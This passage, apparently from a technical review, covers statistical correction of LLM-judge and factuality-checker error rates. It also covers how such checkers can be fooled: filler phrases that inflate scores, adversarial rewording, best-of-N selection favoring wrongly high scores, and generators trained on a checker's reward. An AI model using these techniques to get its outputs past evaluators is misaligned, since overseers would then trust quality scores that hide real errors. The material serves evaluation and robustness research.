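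However, the method still understates differences between generators. In that example, a ten-point drop in quality would appear as a six-point drop. The method is therefore better for getting a rough error rate than for measuring how much a new version has improved. It also needs a checker that returns a score, while Rogan–Gladen works with pass or fail verdicts.

### Error rates from another generator

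Both methods assume that α and β carry over from one generator to the next, but the Yelp results show that they may not. Annotators marked 19.5% of Llama 2 70B's claims and 21.7% of Mistral 7B's as unsupported. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B rejected 50.8% of Llama's claims and 29.7% of Mistral's. If α and β were the same for both models, the 2.2-point difference in π could change the rejection rate by at most 2.2 points, so the checker's error rates must have been very different for the two models.

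A checker's error rates can vary between generators because checkers tend to reject heavy paraphrases and pass subtle errors, and some generators produce more of these than others. Training a generator to pass the checker can shift the rates much further.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what this can do to a comparison. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and a judge marked the answers. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge:

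| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Difference in raw pass rates | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of error rates for both | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the raw pass rates favored Qwen. Correcting both models with the same error rates more than doubled the error, and the resulting 95% interval for Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, −49 to −19, wrongly ruled out a Gemma lead. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (1 − α − β was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen). Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53, which no longer ruled out a Gemma lead but was too wide to show which model was better.

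Fiedler recommends reporting 1 − α − β for each generator, and the difference between them, before trusting a shared correction. A large difference is a clear reason not to share the correction, but sharing can mislead even when the difference is small. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction reported a significant lead for Qwen when the two models were practically tied. Checking the difference also requires labels for both generators, so sharing the correction saves much less labeling.

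### Prediction-powered inference

If each generator needs its own labels anyway, there is a better way to use them. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't estimate α and β at all. It measures how far the checker's pass rate is from the truth on a small labelled sample, then adds that difference to the pass rate on a large unlabelled one:

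- estimate of π = pass rate on the unlabelled texts + (share of good text − pass rate) on the labelled texts

Suppose people label 200 of the better generator's summaries and find 90% good, while the checker passes 84% of the same 200. The checker's pass rate is 6 points too low. If it passes 84% of 1,000 further summaries, adding those 6 points gives an estimate of 90%.

A poor checker can add more noise than information. A later version, PPI++, therefore gives its verdicts a weight, λ:

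- estimate of π = share of good text in the labelled sample + λ × (pass rate on the unlabelled texts − pass rate on the labelled texts)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. When the checker is little better than chance, the best λ is close to 0, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels and remains stable.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for pass or fail verdicts on large samples, the original method always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the checker is perfect. PPI++ with the best λ does better still, and no other standard method can beat it without further assumptions. Their formulas give these 95% intervals for the running example, with 200 random labels and 1,000 automatic verdicts:

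| Method | Interval around 90% |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±8.3 points |
| Original prediction-powered inference | ±5.2 points |
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| PPI++, with a λ of about 0.33 | ±3.7 points |

Adding the checker's 1,000 verdicts to the human labels improves the estimate only about as much as 50 more labels would. Even unlimited verdicts would only match about 64 more labels, because the checker's accuracy limits the gain. If α and β were both 5%, unlimited verdicts would match about 300 more labels.

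Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals, using a tenth of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 labelled votes, but by the usual formula those votes alone would give an interval 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added no precision. They were weak, with 1 − α − β between 0.14 and 0.46.

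Prediction-powered inference is reliable only if the labelled texts have the same share of good text as the unlabelled ones, as Lee and colleagues demonstrate in simulations. Applying the 6-point adjustment from the better generator to the one that gets half its summaries right gives an estimate of 60 + 6, or 66%. Rogan–Gladen correctly gives 50%, as long as α and β are the same for both generators. Fiedler shows that changing λ so that PPI++ can share labels between generators turns it into the Rogan–Gladen formula, with the same instability.

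In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly found that Gemma was ahead but overestimated its lead. The estimate was 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7. The true lead was 4.8 points, just below the interval.

### Certifying that failures are below a limit

When the question is only whether a generator fails rarely enough to release, an uncorrected fail rate can be misleadingly low. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on AggreFact-CNN passes close to 70% of bad outputs (α) and fails close to 6% of good ones (β). At those rates, a generator that fails 25% of the time has a measured fail rate of 12%, which would seem to meet a limit of 15%.

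Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a test that allows for the checker's errors. The user chooses a limit L on the true failure rate and an acceptable risk of certifying a generator that exceeds it, often 5%. With a limit of 15% and the running example's figures, the test works like this:

1. Estimate α and β on the labelled texts. Here, 20 bad and 180 good texts give 30% and 10%.
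2. Work out what fail rate the checker would report for a generator exactly at the limit. This is L(1 − α) + (1 − L)β, or 19%.
3. Subtract a margin for chance. With F for the 19%, it is 1.645 × √[F(1 − F)/n + L²α(1 − α)/m₀ + (1 − L)²β(1 − β)/m₁], or 4.5 points, which leaves 14.5%.
4. Run the checker on the 1,000 unlabelled texts and certify the generator only if the fail rate is below 14.5%.

The generator's true failure rate is 10%, well within the limit, but the generator isn't certified because the checker fails 16% of its texts. If α and β were known exactly, the margin would be 2.0 points and the generator would be certified. Feng and colleagues call this loss of power the "oracle gap".

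The 200 human labels alone would also be enough. The corresponding test without a checker certifies the generator if fewer than 10.8% of the labelled texts are bad, and 10% are. Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which their test is more likely than the human-only test to certify a good generator. If r is the true failure rate, it requires:

- (1 − α − β)² > [L²α(1 − α)/r + (1 − L)²β(1 − β)/(1 − r)] / [r(1 − r)]

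In the example, the left side is 0.36 and the right side is 1.33. A checker with an α of 10% and a β of 5% would barely meet the condition, with 0.72 on the left and 0.65 on the right.

In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot replies, the test beat human labels alone when the judge was good. Versions based on prediction-powered inference usually did better still. Feng and colleagues accept the weaker performance because their test reports α and β, which help a user decide whether to change the judge or collect more labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) identifies the estimate behind the test as Rogan–Gladen, so the test has the same difficulty with weak checkers.

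The test's guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The human labels are correct.
- The labelled and unlabelled texts are independent random samples from the same source, so α and β are the same in both.
- The checker is better than chance.
- The user did not choose the judge by its performance on the same labelled texts.
- The samples are large enough for a normal approximation. The actual risk of a wrong certificate can exceed 5% by an amount that shrinks as the samples grow.

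The last assumption is hardest to meet when the generator is very reliable. If only one text in 200 is bad, a random sample of 200 labelled texts will contain about one bad text, which is far too few to estimate α.

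## How well do checkers hold up when text is altered to pass?

A certificate that a generator rarely fails is valid only while the checker's error rates stay the same, and those rates may change if someone edits texts to pass. For example, a freelance writer can reword an article that an automated checker rejected and submit it again. Training a generator on a checker's verdicts creates similar pressure to produce text that passes, even if no one intends it.

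### Which changes count

A change of verdict is correct when an edit has fixed the error. In the earlier example, the source gives Phyllis Schlafly's age as 92 and the summary gives it as 87. If an editor corrects the age, the summary becomes good and the verdict should change from fail to pass. If the editor leaves the age alone and adds a true sentence about her career, the summary is still bad and should fail.

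A change therefore counts against a checker in only two cases:

- The correct verdict stays the same, but the checker's verdict changes.
- The correct verdict changes, but the checker's verdict stays the same.

A rewording can also turn a wrong verdict into a right one by luck, so it makes sense to start from texts that the checker judged correctly. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) does this for question-answering models. It uses only questions that a model has already answered correctly, and it counts a failure only when the paraphrase keeps the question's meaning and the new answer is wrong.

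### The worst-case false pass rate

The *worst-case false pass rate* is the share of bad texts for which at least one allowed change makes the checker pass them. An allowed change must leave the text bad. Making no change is also allowed, so this rate is never lower than the ordinary false pass rate, α.

The chance that a bad text passes can be much higher when the writer has several versions to try. If each of five versions has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With 50 versions, it is 92%. If each version instead has a 30.6% chance, the average α that Godbole and Jia measured for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, the chance with five versions is 84%.

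As with chunks, the versions probably don't pass or fail independently. Suppose that a tenth of bad texts contain errors so subtle that each version passes half the time, and that the rest never pass. The average chance per version is still 5%, but the worst-case rate for five versions is 9.7%, and adding more versions can't raise it above 10%. Without any assumption about how the errors relate, the rate for five versions lies between 5% and 25%. The only way to find the actual rate is to try several changes on each text, as *Hallucination-R1* does by measuring errors both after one paraphrase and after five.

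The worst-case rate counts texts, not altered versions, so trying more changes on each text does not reduce the number of texts a test needs. If a developer tries five changes on each of 59 bad texts and none earns a pass, the result supports a worst-case rate below about 5%, but not below 1%, even though the checker has given 295 correct verdicts. The result also covers only the changes the developer tried, and allowing more kinds of change can raise the rate but never lower it.

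### Why ordinary accuracy is a poor guide

Two checkers might each pass 5% of bad texts for different reasons. One passes texts whose errors are hard for anyone to spot. The other passes any text that contains a certain phrase, which 5% of bad texts happen to include. An ordinary test can't distinguish the two, but a writer who discovers the phrase can get nearly every bad text past the second checker by adding it, which wouldn't help against the first.

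Real checkers show a similar gap. Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, tested six of them on AdvFact, a collection of 24 sets of altered claims. After reading 140 mistakes made by FactCC, an entailment model trained on artificial errors in news text, they wrote programs to imitate four common causes: replacing a word with its opposite, changing a number or date, changing a name, and leaving out a detail.

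Replacing a word with its opposite is meant to make a claim false, so the correct verdict is always a fail. These are the results for one set of claims from news summaries:

| Checker | Accuracy on unaltered claims | Accuracy after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 86.1% | 13.0% |
| RoBERTa, trained on MultiNLI | 83.3% | 17.2% |
| BERT, trained on MultiNLI | 79.9% | 34.2% |
| FEQA, which compares answers to questions | 77.9% | 29.4% |
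| DAE, which checks grammatical relations | 71.8% | 24.2% |
| ELECTRA, trained on MultiNLI | 68.8% | 46.1% |

The two checkers that were most accurate on unaltered claims were the two least accurate on altered ones. The altered claims were all false, and FactCC passed 87% of them. Part of the contrast comes from using plain accuracy, which can favor lenient checkers on the unaltered claims but penalizes them when every claim is false. The rankings may therefore partly reflect how lenient each checker is.

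A strict checker can also look robust just because it rejects most claims, true or false. When the claims came from summaries written by people, FactCC's accuracy rose from 41% to 63% after the replacement. It was already rejecting most of these claims, probably because they were heavy paraphrases, and the replacement made rejection the right answer. It accepted 41% of the original claims and 37% of the false ones, so its verdict hardly depended on whether the claim was true.

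The programs that make these alterations sometimes make mistakes. Chen and colleagues had people examine 50 examples of each kind and found that more than 90% had the correct label and about 85% were grammatical. A few of the checkers' apparent failures are therefore faults in the test, but far too few to explain a false pass rate of 87%.

### Additions with no content

Replacing a word with its opposite tests whether a checker detects a new error. Someone trying to get a bad text through instead needs a change that leaves the error in place but lets the text pass the check. Ramprasad and Wallace tried a very simple change of this kind, adding fixed phrases with no factual content to the end of summaries and comparing the scores before and after. The phrases can't make a bad summary good, so the scores should barely change.

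Adding filler phrases to summaries raised their scores from SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by 0.1 to 0.15 on average. Scores rose about as much when human editors corrected real errors, although SummaC's score didn't rise at all for the corrections. The phrases alone scored over 0.2 higher than the real summaries. The gains from adding filler were often larger than the score difference between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and those by much smaller models, so a generator that habitually added filler could rank higher without becoming more accurate.

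Supported but irrelevant content had a similar effect. When Ramprasad and Wallace added a random sentence from the source to a summary that contained errors, most checkers raised the summary's score at least as much as they did for a correction.

The empty phrases barely affected the GPT-4o-mini judge, but judges are known to be vulnerable to text written to manipulate them. The judge also did worse when the source was altered. With ordinary Wikipedia articles, it scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases. With articles rewritten to state something false, it did so in 3.1% of cases, apparently because the unsupported summary matched what it had learned in training.

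Ramprasad and Wallace acknowledge the objection that summaries with such additions are unlike the texts these checkers were built for, so perhaps nobody should expect sensible scores. They answer that developers present the checkers as suitable for any pair of source and summary. The objection has some force if the only concern is accidental errors by a generator, but little if someone is trying to pass the check, because that person can submit unusual text.

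A more serious limitation, as in their rewording experiment, is that they report scores instead of verdicts, and a large rise in score doesn't always turn a fail into a pass. In one example they picked for illustration, a claim's AlignScore rose from 0.33 to 0.76, which would change a fail to a pass at a threshold of 0.5. In the other, a claim's MiniCheck score rose more, from 0.005 to 0.49, but would still fall just below that threshold. The experiment shows that filler can change scores a lot, but it doesn't measure the worst-case false pass rate.

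### Scores that fall as errors accumulate

Some researchers have instead added errors in stages to see whether the score falls with each one. In *GO FIGURE* (2020), Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues proposed five conditions that a measure of factual accuracy should meet:

- Its scores lie between that of an unrelated summary and that of a faithful one.
- The score falls as errors accumulate.
- This holds for every type of error.
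- It also holds for different kinds of text.
- The scores agree with human judgment.

In one study, researchers inserted one, two or three errors into 500 human-written summaries from each of three collections, then ran ten measures on them. Most were general measures of text quality, not dedicated checkers. Some gave higher scores to summaries with more errors. On one-sentence BBC summaries, ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, rose from 10.76 to 10.92 as the number of errors not involving names went from one to three.

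Gabriel and colleagues judged the measures mainly by the correlation between the number of errors and the average score, where −1 means that the average declines in a straight line as errors increase. This correlation can be strong even when the score barely changes. FEQA's average fell from 23.2 to 15.8 as errors in names increased, but only from 26.9 to 26.1 for other errors, and the correlation was −1.00 in both cases. Although FEQA responded to planted errors, its scores had almost no correlation (0.04) with the accidental errors that people found in 250 summaries by a real model.

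A study from September 2026 applied the same idea to longer answers. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, with answers drawn from Wikipedia. A language model wrote five versions of each answer, from a faithful paraphrase to one with most of its key facts changed. For instance, an answer about US independence first gets a wrong month, then a wrong year, and in the last version has the colonies breaking away from Spain. The methods compared each version with the original answer:

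| Method | Correlation with the level of error | Correlation of the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models as judges | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini checking each claim | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Small entailment model checking each claim | −0.82 and −0.83 | −0.96 and −0.94 |

Claim-by-claim checking tracked the errors better than a single overall judgment. Both methods used Llama 3.3 70B, which makes the comparison fairer. When Llama judged each answer as a whole, its scores had a correlation of −0.74 with the errors. When it only split the answers into claims and the small entailment model checked them, the correlation was −0.83.

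This doesn't show that the judges were worse at catching bad answers. The designers created the five levels by changing more and more of the facts, and a claim-by-claim score is essentially the share of facts that are right, so the two almost have to match closely. A checker that gave every faithful paraphrase 1 and every altered answer 0 would be a perfect filter, yet its correlation with the levels would be only −0.71, within the range of the judges. False pass rates would have shown whether the judges missed more bad answers.

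An earlier test called FBI, which Gharsallah and colleagues describe, provides better evidence that judges miss errors. It consists of 2,400 examples made by adding errors to answers, and on average judges missed the drop in quality more than half the time. Gharsallah and colleagues ran their own experiments in 2025 using open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, so newer judges may do better. They did not test changes that preserve the facts, and they point out that a checker can track errors accurately and still give high scores to text padded with filler.

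### Training on difficult examples

One defense is to add altered texts to the checker's training data. Chen and colleagues trained a version of FactCC with 34,912 extra examples made by their four kinds of change. These are its accuracies on the same set of news claims as before:

| Claims | Without the extra examples | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88% | 88% |
| Word replaced with its opposite | 9% | 80% |
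| Number or date changed | 52% | 87% |
| Name changed | 82% | 87% |
| Detail left out | 86% | 97% |

The improvement is very large, and performance on ordinary claims barely drops. But the same programs altered both the training and test claims, so the table shows that the model learned to handle these four changes and gives little evidence about how it would handle others.

Checkers face a harder test when people are free to invent their own changes. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues paid writers to fool an entailment model. Each writer received a passage and a label, wrote a hypothesis that fitted the label, and saw the model's prediction. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people then confirmed the labels of the examples that had fooled the model. After each round, the researchers trained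 a stronger model on the results and had the writers try to fool that one.

The first model was about 91% accurate on photo captions, yet the writers used a median of only two tries per passage. In the first round, people confirmed that the model was wrong in 18% of all attempts. That share fell to 8% in the second round and 9% in the third, so training on earlier rounds made the model harder to fool. But even with a 9% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts would be 61%, and these writers could learn from each failure.

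Adding the resulting dataset, ANLI, to the training data of a RoBERTa model had these effects on its accuracy:

| Test | Without ANLI | With ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Photo captions | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| MultiNLI | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| ANLI, round 1 | 54.0% | 73.8% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 24.2% | 48.9% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 22.4% | 44.4% |

Guessing would score 33%. The training again did not reduce accuracy on ordinary tests, and it roughly doubled accuracy on the two later rounds, though the model still got more than half of those examples wrong. A model trained on the first two rounds but not the third scored 71% on round 1 and only 20% on round 3. The round 3 score is low partly because that test was built only from examples that fooled models of this kind. It also means the writers kept finding new weaknesses after the researchers had trained away some of the old ones.

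Some of the gain may not come from better use of the passage. Nie and colleagues also trained a model on the hypotheses alone, without the passages. It scored 46% on round 2 and 43% on round 3, almost as much as the full model. They take this as a sign of how difficult the examples are, but the full model may have learned the writers' habits, as earlier models did with the photo captions. Progress was also uneven across other tests. Accuracy rose from 62% to 81% on a test of numerical reasoning but stayed at 62% on a test of negation.

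Training on *contrastive* pairs makes some of these shortcuts less useful. VitaminC, the collection of Wikipedia edits mentioned earlier, pairs each claim with two nearly identical pieces of evidence, one that supports it and one that doesn't. For example, one edit updated a hybrid car's sales figure from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The claim that the car sold more than 5 million is false according to the old sentence and true according to the new one. As with MiniCheck's paired documents, a model that looks only at the claim can't get both cases right.

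Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C!*, measured how often a model changed its verdict when a change in the evidence required it. A model trained on FEVER, an older collection of claims based on Wikipedia, did so in 56% of cases. Adding VitaminC, a dataset built from Wikipedia edits, to its training raised this to 86%. A larger model improved from 65% to 91%. The larger model's accuracy also rose from 73% to 81% on claims that other researchers had written to break FEVER models. This is better evidence of general robustness because those claims did not come from Wikipedia edits. Its accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims fell by only 0.4 points.

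The benefit of contrastive training was less clear on 186 claims reworded to include words that mislead FEVER models. When Schuster and colleagues added VitaminC to the FEVER training data, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 3% to 72%. But a model of the same size trained only on MultiNLI, which has no contrastive pairs, scored 69%. Much of the weakness on these claims therefore seems to have come from training on FEVER.

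### Scoring each sentence separately

A developer can also counter filler without changing the model, by using the lowest sentence score instead of the average. Suppose a one-sentence summary scores 0.10. Adding a filler sentence that scores 0.95 raises the average to 0.525, enough to pass at a threshold of 0.5, but the lowest score is still 0.10, so the summary still fails.

This doesn't help against changes inside the bad sentence itself, and it has the cost described earlier of failing more good texts.

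Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, give an idea of the benefit and the cost. They ran one entailment model, DeBERTa-v3-large, in two ways: on the whole text at once, and on each claim separately with a rule that a single contradicted claim fails the text. Three different language models took turns splitting the text into claims, which accounts for the ranges in the table. The last column follows from the published precision and recall:

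| Test set | Method | Bad texts caught, of 100 | Good texts failed per 100 bad ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Whole text | 52 | 10 |
| News summaries | Separate claims | 96 to 100 | 53 to 72 |
| Summaries with planted errors | Whole text | 39 | 29 |
| Summaries with planted errors | Separate claims | 86 to 95 | 52 to 81 |

On the news summaries, α fell from 48% to 4% or less, but at least five times as many good texts failed. The trade-off was better on the planted errors, where the checker caught more than twice as many bad texts and wrongly failed about two to three times as many good ones.

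Oukelmoun and colleagues attribute the weak results on whole texts to a "dilution effect", in which correct statements hide an error. They admit that they can't isolate this effect, because the claim-by-claim version also split the source into chunks of five different sizes. They also didn't add filler to any text, so the experiment supports the defense only indirectly.

### Combining unlike checkers

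A change that fools one checker may not fool another. If a text must pass two checkers, the same version has to fool both, so the pair's worst-case false pass rate can't be higher than the lower of their separate rates. In the experiment with empty phrases, the small checkers' inflated scores would have mattered little if the text also had to pass the GPT-4o-mini judge.

Averaging two checkers' scores gives no such guarantee. If filler raises one score by 0.4 and leaves the other unchanged, the average still rises by 0.2, which may be enough to pass. Requiring text to pass both checkers is safer but rejects more good text, as in the earlier example of a judge that rechecks what a small checker passed.

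The checkers also need to have different weaknesses. In the later rounds of ANLI, writers tried to fool a group of RoBERTa models that differed only in their random starting points, and the model that responded changed from turn to turn. RoBERTa still scored below chance on the resulting test examples, so the whole group shared its weaknesses. BERT, a weaker model on ordinary tests, scored 33% on round 3 after training on the first two rounds, compared with 20% for RoBERTa. BERT's score is no better than guessing, but the gap suggests that some examples exploited faults particular to RoBERTa.

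Combining checkers helps more when they work in different ways. *TRUE* found that entailment models and systems that compare answers to questions complement each other on ordinary text. *MENLI* (2022) combined entailment scores with similarity measures such as BERTScore to evaluate translations and summaries. The combinations were 15% to 30% more robust to altered text than the similarity measures alone, and 5% to 30% better on ordinary benchmarks. Much of this improvement is probably due to the weakness of the similarity measures. On altered translations, entailment scores alone beat the best standard measure of the same type by roughly 30% to 50%.

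Combining two checkers may add little when one is already good. Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Ev2R*, averaged the scores of GPT-4o and a small entailment model to rate the evidence that fact-checking systems retrieve. On real-world claims, the combined score had a correlation of 0.50 with human verdicts, compared with 0.49 for the entailment model alone and 0.30 for GPT-4o alone. They also altered the evidence, for example by adding typos, repeating sentences or deleting parts of it, but reported the effects on each component separately. Whether the combined score is harder to fool than the entailment model alone remains untested.

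## What happens when a generator is selected or trained on a checker's verdicts?

Bad texts can get past a checker even if nobody edits them to pass. Many systems discard a text that fails and have the generator try again until one passes. On each attempt, the chance of a good text that passes is π(1 − β) and the chance of a bad text that passes is (1 − π)α. The system stops at the first pass, whichever attempt that is, so:

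- share of accepted texts that are good = π(1 − β) / [π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α]

Suppose a generator succeeds 5% of the time on a hard task, and the checker's α and β are both 10%. Then 4.5% of attempts are good and pass, while 9.5% are bad and pass, so 32% of accepted texts are good, compared with 5% of all attempts. With one attempt, 14% of requests end with an accepted text. Allowing ten attempts raises this to 78%, and with fifty nearly all requests do, but the share of accepted texts that are good stays at 32%.

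A lower α helps much more than a lower β. Cutting β to zero would raise the share of good texts from 32% to 34%, while cutting α to 1% would raise it to 83%. False fails mainly increase the number of attempts needed.

### Retrying when some tasks are harder

Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes long runs of retries less reliable than short ones. Suppose half of all requests are easy (π = 90%) and half are hard (π = 5%), with the same checker. With one attempt each, 89% of accepted texts are good, because most answer easy requests. With unlimited retries, every hard request eventually gets an accepted text, and the share of accepted texts that are good falls to 65%. Per 100 requests, good accepted texts rise from 43 to 65, but bad ones rise from 5 to 35.

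Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in computer programs. They used the tests that come with the HumanEval programming tasks as the checker, and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. They gave each correct program that passed the checker a value of 1 and tried several penalties for a faulty one that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computation were free. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero. For some other models and lower penalties, the best limit was much higher.

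They also found that a weak model often can't match a strong one by retrying. If GPT-4o's first attempts are correct more often than the weak model's passing programs are, no number of retries will make the weak model as accurate.

A checker's error rate can depend on the generator. In a later test, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that the HumanEval tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models' accepted programs were more often wrong, because Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that are accepted (α), while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong. If all correct programs pass, a model that is right 90% of the time with an α of 31% has errors in 3% of its accepted programs, while one that is right 10%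 of the time with an α of 1.5% has errors in 12%.

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily raise the limit on quality. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Using the majority verdict of nine judge calls instead of a single call raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine calls improved final accuracy by 4.8 points when the system chose from 64 answers.

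### Picking the highest score

If the checker returns a score, a system can instead generate a fixed number of texts and keep the one with the highest score. This favors texts whose scores are wrongly high, even though it seems stricter than accepting anything above a threshold. Suppose half of a generator's texts are bad, and one in 100 of those has a feature that earns it a higher score than any good text. Such texts make up 0.5% of the output, but the system picks one of them 5% of the time when it chooses from ten texts, 39% with 100, and 99% with 1,000.

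Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out when this happens. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of n scores is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. Suppose good texts average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and bad texts average 0 with a standard deviation of 2:

| Texts of each kind | Highest good score | Highest bad score |
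|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| 90 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.7 | 7.4 |

The good texts' higher average matters most in a small group, and the bad texts' wider spread matters most in a large one. The two highest scores are about equal at:

- n = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

Here that number is exp(9/2), or about 90, and generating more texts than that makes the selected text more likely to be bad. If the good texts have the wider spread, generating more texts helps. Retrying with a threshold also has a limit for any one task, but its accuracy doesn't fall toward zero as this method's can.

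Yano and colleagues used six *reward models* (models trained to score answers) to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some settings, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of answers grew.

They also tested a rule for stopping early. After at least 32 answers, a program fits two bell curves to the scores, assumes that the one with the higher average represents right answers, and stops if the number of answers has passed the point where it estimates accuracy starts to fall. With a reward model especially prone to these declines, the rule improved accuracy on problems where accuracy would otherwise have fallen, and it needed fewer answers. It didn't improve accuracy on the other problems, and it would mislead a user whose checker gives wrong answers a higher average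 score than right ones.

Iyengar compared the two ways of selecting answers on MATH-500 and GPQA. On MATH-500, picking the answer with the highest score from a combination of checkers gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for picking an answer that judges accepted. On GPQA, the highest score gave about 43%, and a single judge call gave 46% to 49%. The safest way to choose between the methods is therefore to try both on a small labelled set. These experiments used mathematics, science and code, but the same reason may explain why the early attempt to choose summaries by entailment score sometimes increased errors.

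### Revising on a judge's reports

A generator can also revise a rejected text using the checker's list of faults. Kumar and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on 1,080 responses to instructions with 1,664 constraints, such as a required format or length. Two models with 8 and 14 billion parameters revised their own responses, and a program counted how many constraints the new versions met. The researchers ran similar tests on factual questions and arithmetic problems:

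| | Constraints met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic solved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| After reports from a judge that could not see the needed material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| After reports from a judge that could see it | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| After an instruction only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| After a correct report of failures | 90% | 81% | 91% |

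In the first test, the judge without the needed material saw only the response. Its reports led the models to fix 90 failed constraints and break 331 that they had met. When told only to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly reported 185 of the 331 as failures, and the other 146 broke as side effects of other edits. Over three rounds of judging and revision on 300 of the responses, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

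Few developers would hide the whole request from a judge, but many keep rules in separate instructions that the judge never receives. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran another test in which the judge received the user's request without the constraints. The share of constraints met still fell by 8 points, ending 14 points lower than after simply asking for a revision.

The results of the other two tests are less clear. On factual questions, the uninformed judge did about as badly as simply telling the model to revise. On arithmetic, simply telling the model to revise was the worst option, and the model changed 69 of 265 correct solutions to incorrect ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can reread an instruction to check its work, but has nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation.

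The choice of judge also mattered. Reports from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge used in the table, barely helped on questions and made the arithmetic results slightly worse, even when it had the material. Reports from Claude Haiku 4.5 improved all three results, by 7, 16 and 6 points, when it had the material, and lowered all three when it didn't. The revising models were small, and a stronger one might act on fewer of the false complaints.

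### An entailment score as a reward

Training has a more lasting effect than selection or revision because it changes the generator itself. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The reward was the logarithm of an entailment model's estimated probability that the article entailed the summary.

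A generator could earn that reward by copying a sentence or saying almost nothing. To limit this, Roit and colleagues penalized summaries that the trained model found much more probable than the original model did. This is called a *KL penalty* (after Kullback and Leibler). With w for its weight:

- reward = (1 − w) × log(entailment probability) − w × log(probability under trained model / probability under original model)

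Suppose a summary's entailment probability rises from 0.5 to 0.99. With a w of 0.1, this gain would offset the penalty for making the summary about 470 times as probable. With a w of 0.2, it would offset an increase of only about 15 times. These were the results for the largest generator, which had 11 billion parameters:

| | Original model | w = 0.1 | w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the entailment model | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
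| Supported, according to people | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Covers the important information, according to people | 61.6% | 78.0% | 70.6% |
| Concise, according to people | 35.0% | 61.0% | 45.3% |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |

The share of supported summaries doubled with the weaker penalty, and human raters confirmed the improvement. The two penalties are harder to compare with each other, because the model with the stronger one also sampled words less randomly.

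The summaries lost some detail. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases where the entailment model's verdict changed during training. The generator had dropped a detail, such as a place or a cause, in 27 of them and had become vaguer in 13, for example by changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth". Human raters seem not to have minded, since their ratings for important information and conciseness rose. But the smallest generator, with 220 million parameters, ended up with summaries half as long as human-written ones.

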